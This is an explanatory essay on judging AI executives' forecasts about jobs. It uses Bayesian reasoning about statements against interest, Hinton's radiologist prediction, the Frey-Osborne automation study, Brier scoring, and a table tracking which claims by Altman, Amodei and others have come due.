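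A statement that damages the speaker's interests is much better evidence than one that serves them, even though the speaker is less likely to make it. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an executive would make it 40% of the time if it were true but only 10% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 true cases and 100 false ones, the listener would hear it in 40 and 10 respectively, so hearing it should raise their belief to 80%.

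The ratio of the two probabilities, about 1.3 for the first statement and 4 for the second, determines how far the listener's belief should move. The listener multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds, so the starting belief still matters a lot.

| Belief beforehand | After the self-serving claim | After the claim against interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% |
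| 90% | 92% | 97% |

An executive's silence can be more informative than the optimistic claim. In the first example, the executive stays silent in 10 of the true cases and 30 of the false ones, so a listener who expected the claim and didn't hear it should lower a 50% belief to 25%. Five independent statements of this kind would raise a 50% belief to 78%, but one person repeating a claim in five interviews adds very little because the motive is the same every time.

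These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure them for a particular executive. They also cover honest mistakes. A chief executive who sincerely believes in a golden age will predict one whether or not it is coming, so knowing that Altman is sincere would not make his prediction much more reliable.

### Whether Amodei's warning goes against his interest

Amodei presents his warning as a duty. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI companies must be honest about what is coming, and he asked critics who call the warnings hype to consider what happens if they are right. Telling the public that your product may take their jobs has real drawbacks for a company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing names Amodei's reputation as a risk to investors.

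Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence that the dangers it describes are likely. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, because investors may sue over one they left out.

The timing of Amodei's warnings is some evidence that he is sincere. In May 2026 he argued that automating most of a job could make workers far more productive, but in June he went back to warning that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Lichtenberg reports that he also called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. If he were only trying to help his company's stock market listing, he would probably have kept the more reassuring message.

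However, CNN (2025) called Amodei a salesman with an interest in making his product seem inevitable and "so powerful it's scary". The employers who would save on wages are also his potential customers, and taxpayers would pay for most of the remedies he proposes. His warning therefore seems only slightly against his interest. If he would give it with probability 0.5 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, hearing it should raise a 50% belief to about 63% and a 10% belief to about 16%.

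Readers can also judge Amodei's forecast on its economics, whatever his motives. The labour economist Sojourner told CNN that Amodei's combination of high unemployment and fast growth would need a 30% jump in labour productivity, far beyond anything computers achieved in the 1980s and 1990s. A gain of that size no longer sounds quite so extreme. Forecasters on Metaculus expect productivity to rise by about 28%, but over the ten years from 2025 to 2035 and with only a small fall in employment.

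### Radiologists, ten years later

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and hospitals are short of them. Training places for new radiologists also reached a record 1,208 in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa).

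Hinton was much closer to being right about the technology. By 2017 an AI model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such models could lose up to 20 percentage points of performance at hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Insurers and regulators also wanted a doctor to sign off on the results. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and demand for scans has grown since.

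Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it.

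For young people, the advice did more harm than the forecast itself. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew several people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Anyone who was put off in 2016 missed a well-paid job, and their absence may have made the shortage worse. A warning about jobs can therefore turn out wrong because workers believe it and avoid the field, though it can also come true because employers believe it and hire less.

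Radiology is still a poor guide to junior office work. The law rarely requires a person to sign off on a spreadsheet, and a trainee analyst has fewer other duties to fall back on. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

### What the 47% figure did and did not predict

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a famous Oxford study, estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of being automated by computers. Experts in machine learning judged whether computers could do all the tasks of 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 702. Occupations with at least a 0.7 probability of automation counted as high risk.

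Osborne and Frey's study estimated what machines could do. It did not try to work out how many jobs would go or how fast. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018). Many readers nevertheless took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes it as a prediction that technology would probably eliminate those jobs within 20 years, and mocks it for failing.

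That defence is mostly fair, but the original work did suggest a timescale. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) quotes passages from it that mention "perhaps a decade or two" and suggest that computers would replace the most vulnerable occupations relatively soon. The paper also found that the 47% figure depended heavily on an arbitrary cut-off. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7, 64% of workers counted as high risk, and with 0.9 only 31% did.

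Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The risk scores added nothing useful to the older method of asking how routine a job is. Employment of personal care aides, which had been rated high-risk, nearly doubled.

Some older forecasts were right. Osborne and Frey point out that the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that routine jobs would decline, and that later research confirmed this. But Simon gave no timetable, so his prediction would have been little help to a clerk deciding whether to take a job at the time.

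Altman's abandoned expectation of faster entry-level job losses belongs on this list. He said his intuitions "were just off", but he had never published a number, so nobody can say how far. Given the payroll records for young workers, he may have overcorrected.

### How accurate experts are

Experts in general have an unimpressive forecasting record. Of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. On those, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

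The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though no better than extending the trend. This is a good reason to prefer the median forecast of many people to the opinion of one executive, however well informed.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for instance, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. AI's effect on jobs may resemble both, because better software can arrive quickly while firms take years to make the changes needed to use it. None of the tournament's 38 questions concerned employment, so it offers no direct evidence on who forecasts jobs best. Accuracy on these short-term questions also gave the researchers almost no evidence about which views of the distant future to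 trust.

### Turning "the luckiest kid in all of history" into a forecast

Nobody can prove Altman wrong about how lucky he would feel if he were 22. A testable forecast would need a measure, a population, a date and a threshold that everyone accepts in advance. His remark could mean several things, and the thresholds below are only examples.

| Meaning of "lucky" | Measure | Population | Date | True if |
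|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding work is easy | Average unemployment rate | US graduates aged 22 to 27 | 2030 | Below 3.6%, as in March 2019 |
| Jobs make use of a degree | Underemployment rate | US graduates aged 22 to 27 | 2030 | Below 40% |
| Pay is better than ever | Median full-time pay after inflation | US graduates aged 22 to 27 | 2030 | The highest on record |
| Starting a firm is easier | New firms with at least one employee | US founders under 30 | 2030 | Twice the number in 2025 |

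The four versions could easily have different answers. If firms hire only a few exceptional graduates, for example, pay might reach a record while unemployment is high. Metaculus forecasters see less than a one-in-four chance that unemployment among new graduates will be below 7.1% in 2030, so they would consider the first version very unlikely.

Amodei's warning also needs to be specific enough to test. He could predict, for example, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI in ADP's records will fall by at least half between May 2025 and May 2030. He would also have to replace "could" with a probability, because the jobs' survival would count against a forecast of 80% but hardly against one of 20%.

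Even a precise forecast can come true for reasons other than AI, since a recession could also raise graduate unemployment. Metaculus deals with part of this problem by asking what will happen to total employment if the economy grows. The median forecast is then a fall of 1.2% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 2.2% without that condition.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If two people forecast whether unemployment among recent graduates will exceed 7% at the end of 2027, the outcome counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each person's score then falls between 0, which is perfect, and 1, which is the worst possible.

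| Forecast | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A useful benchmark is 0.25, the score of somebody who always answers 50%. The score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because even a good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky, so the average over many questions matters more.

The score also discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Forecasters have the opposite incentive in interviews, because certainty makes a better headline and nobody scores their predictions.

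### Which executive claims have come due

Most of the executives' claims are still open or impossible to check.

| Claim | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents will help people discover new knowledge | 2026 | Came true |
| Altman: AI will quickly eliminate many entry-level office jobs | No public date | Withdrawn in May 2026 |
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | One to five years from May 2025 | Did not happen within a year; open until May 2030 |
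| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | One to five years from May 2025 | Open, but without an agreed measure |
| McCrory: AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Open |
| Altman: graduates could have new, very well-paid jobs | 2035 | Open, but too vague to score |
| Altman: one person can build a billion-dollar company | None | One example would confirm it; nothing can refute it |
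| Altman: small businesses will boom | None | Cannot fail without a date |
| Altman: there will be no jobs apocalypse | None | Cannot be checked without a definition |
| Huang: people will lose their jobs to people who use AI | None | Cannot be checked |

The claim about technology came true, but Altman withdrew the one about jobs. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, though Hinton's forecast had a similar outcome.

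McCrory's forecast is the next that can be checked. Unemployment was 4.2% when he made it, and if the rate is still close to that in July 2027, he will have been right. If it has risen to 6%, economists will have to agree on how much of the increase AI caused before they can judge his forecast.
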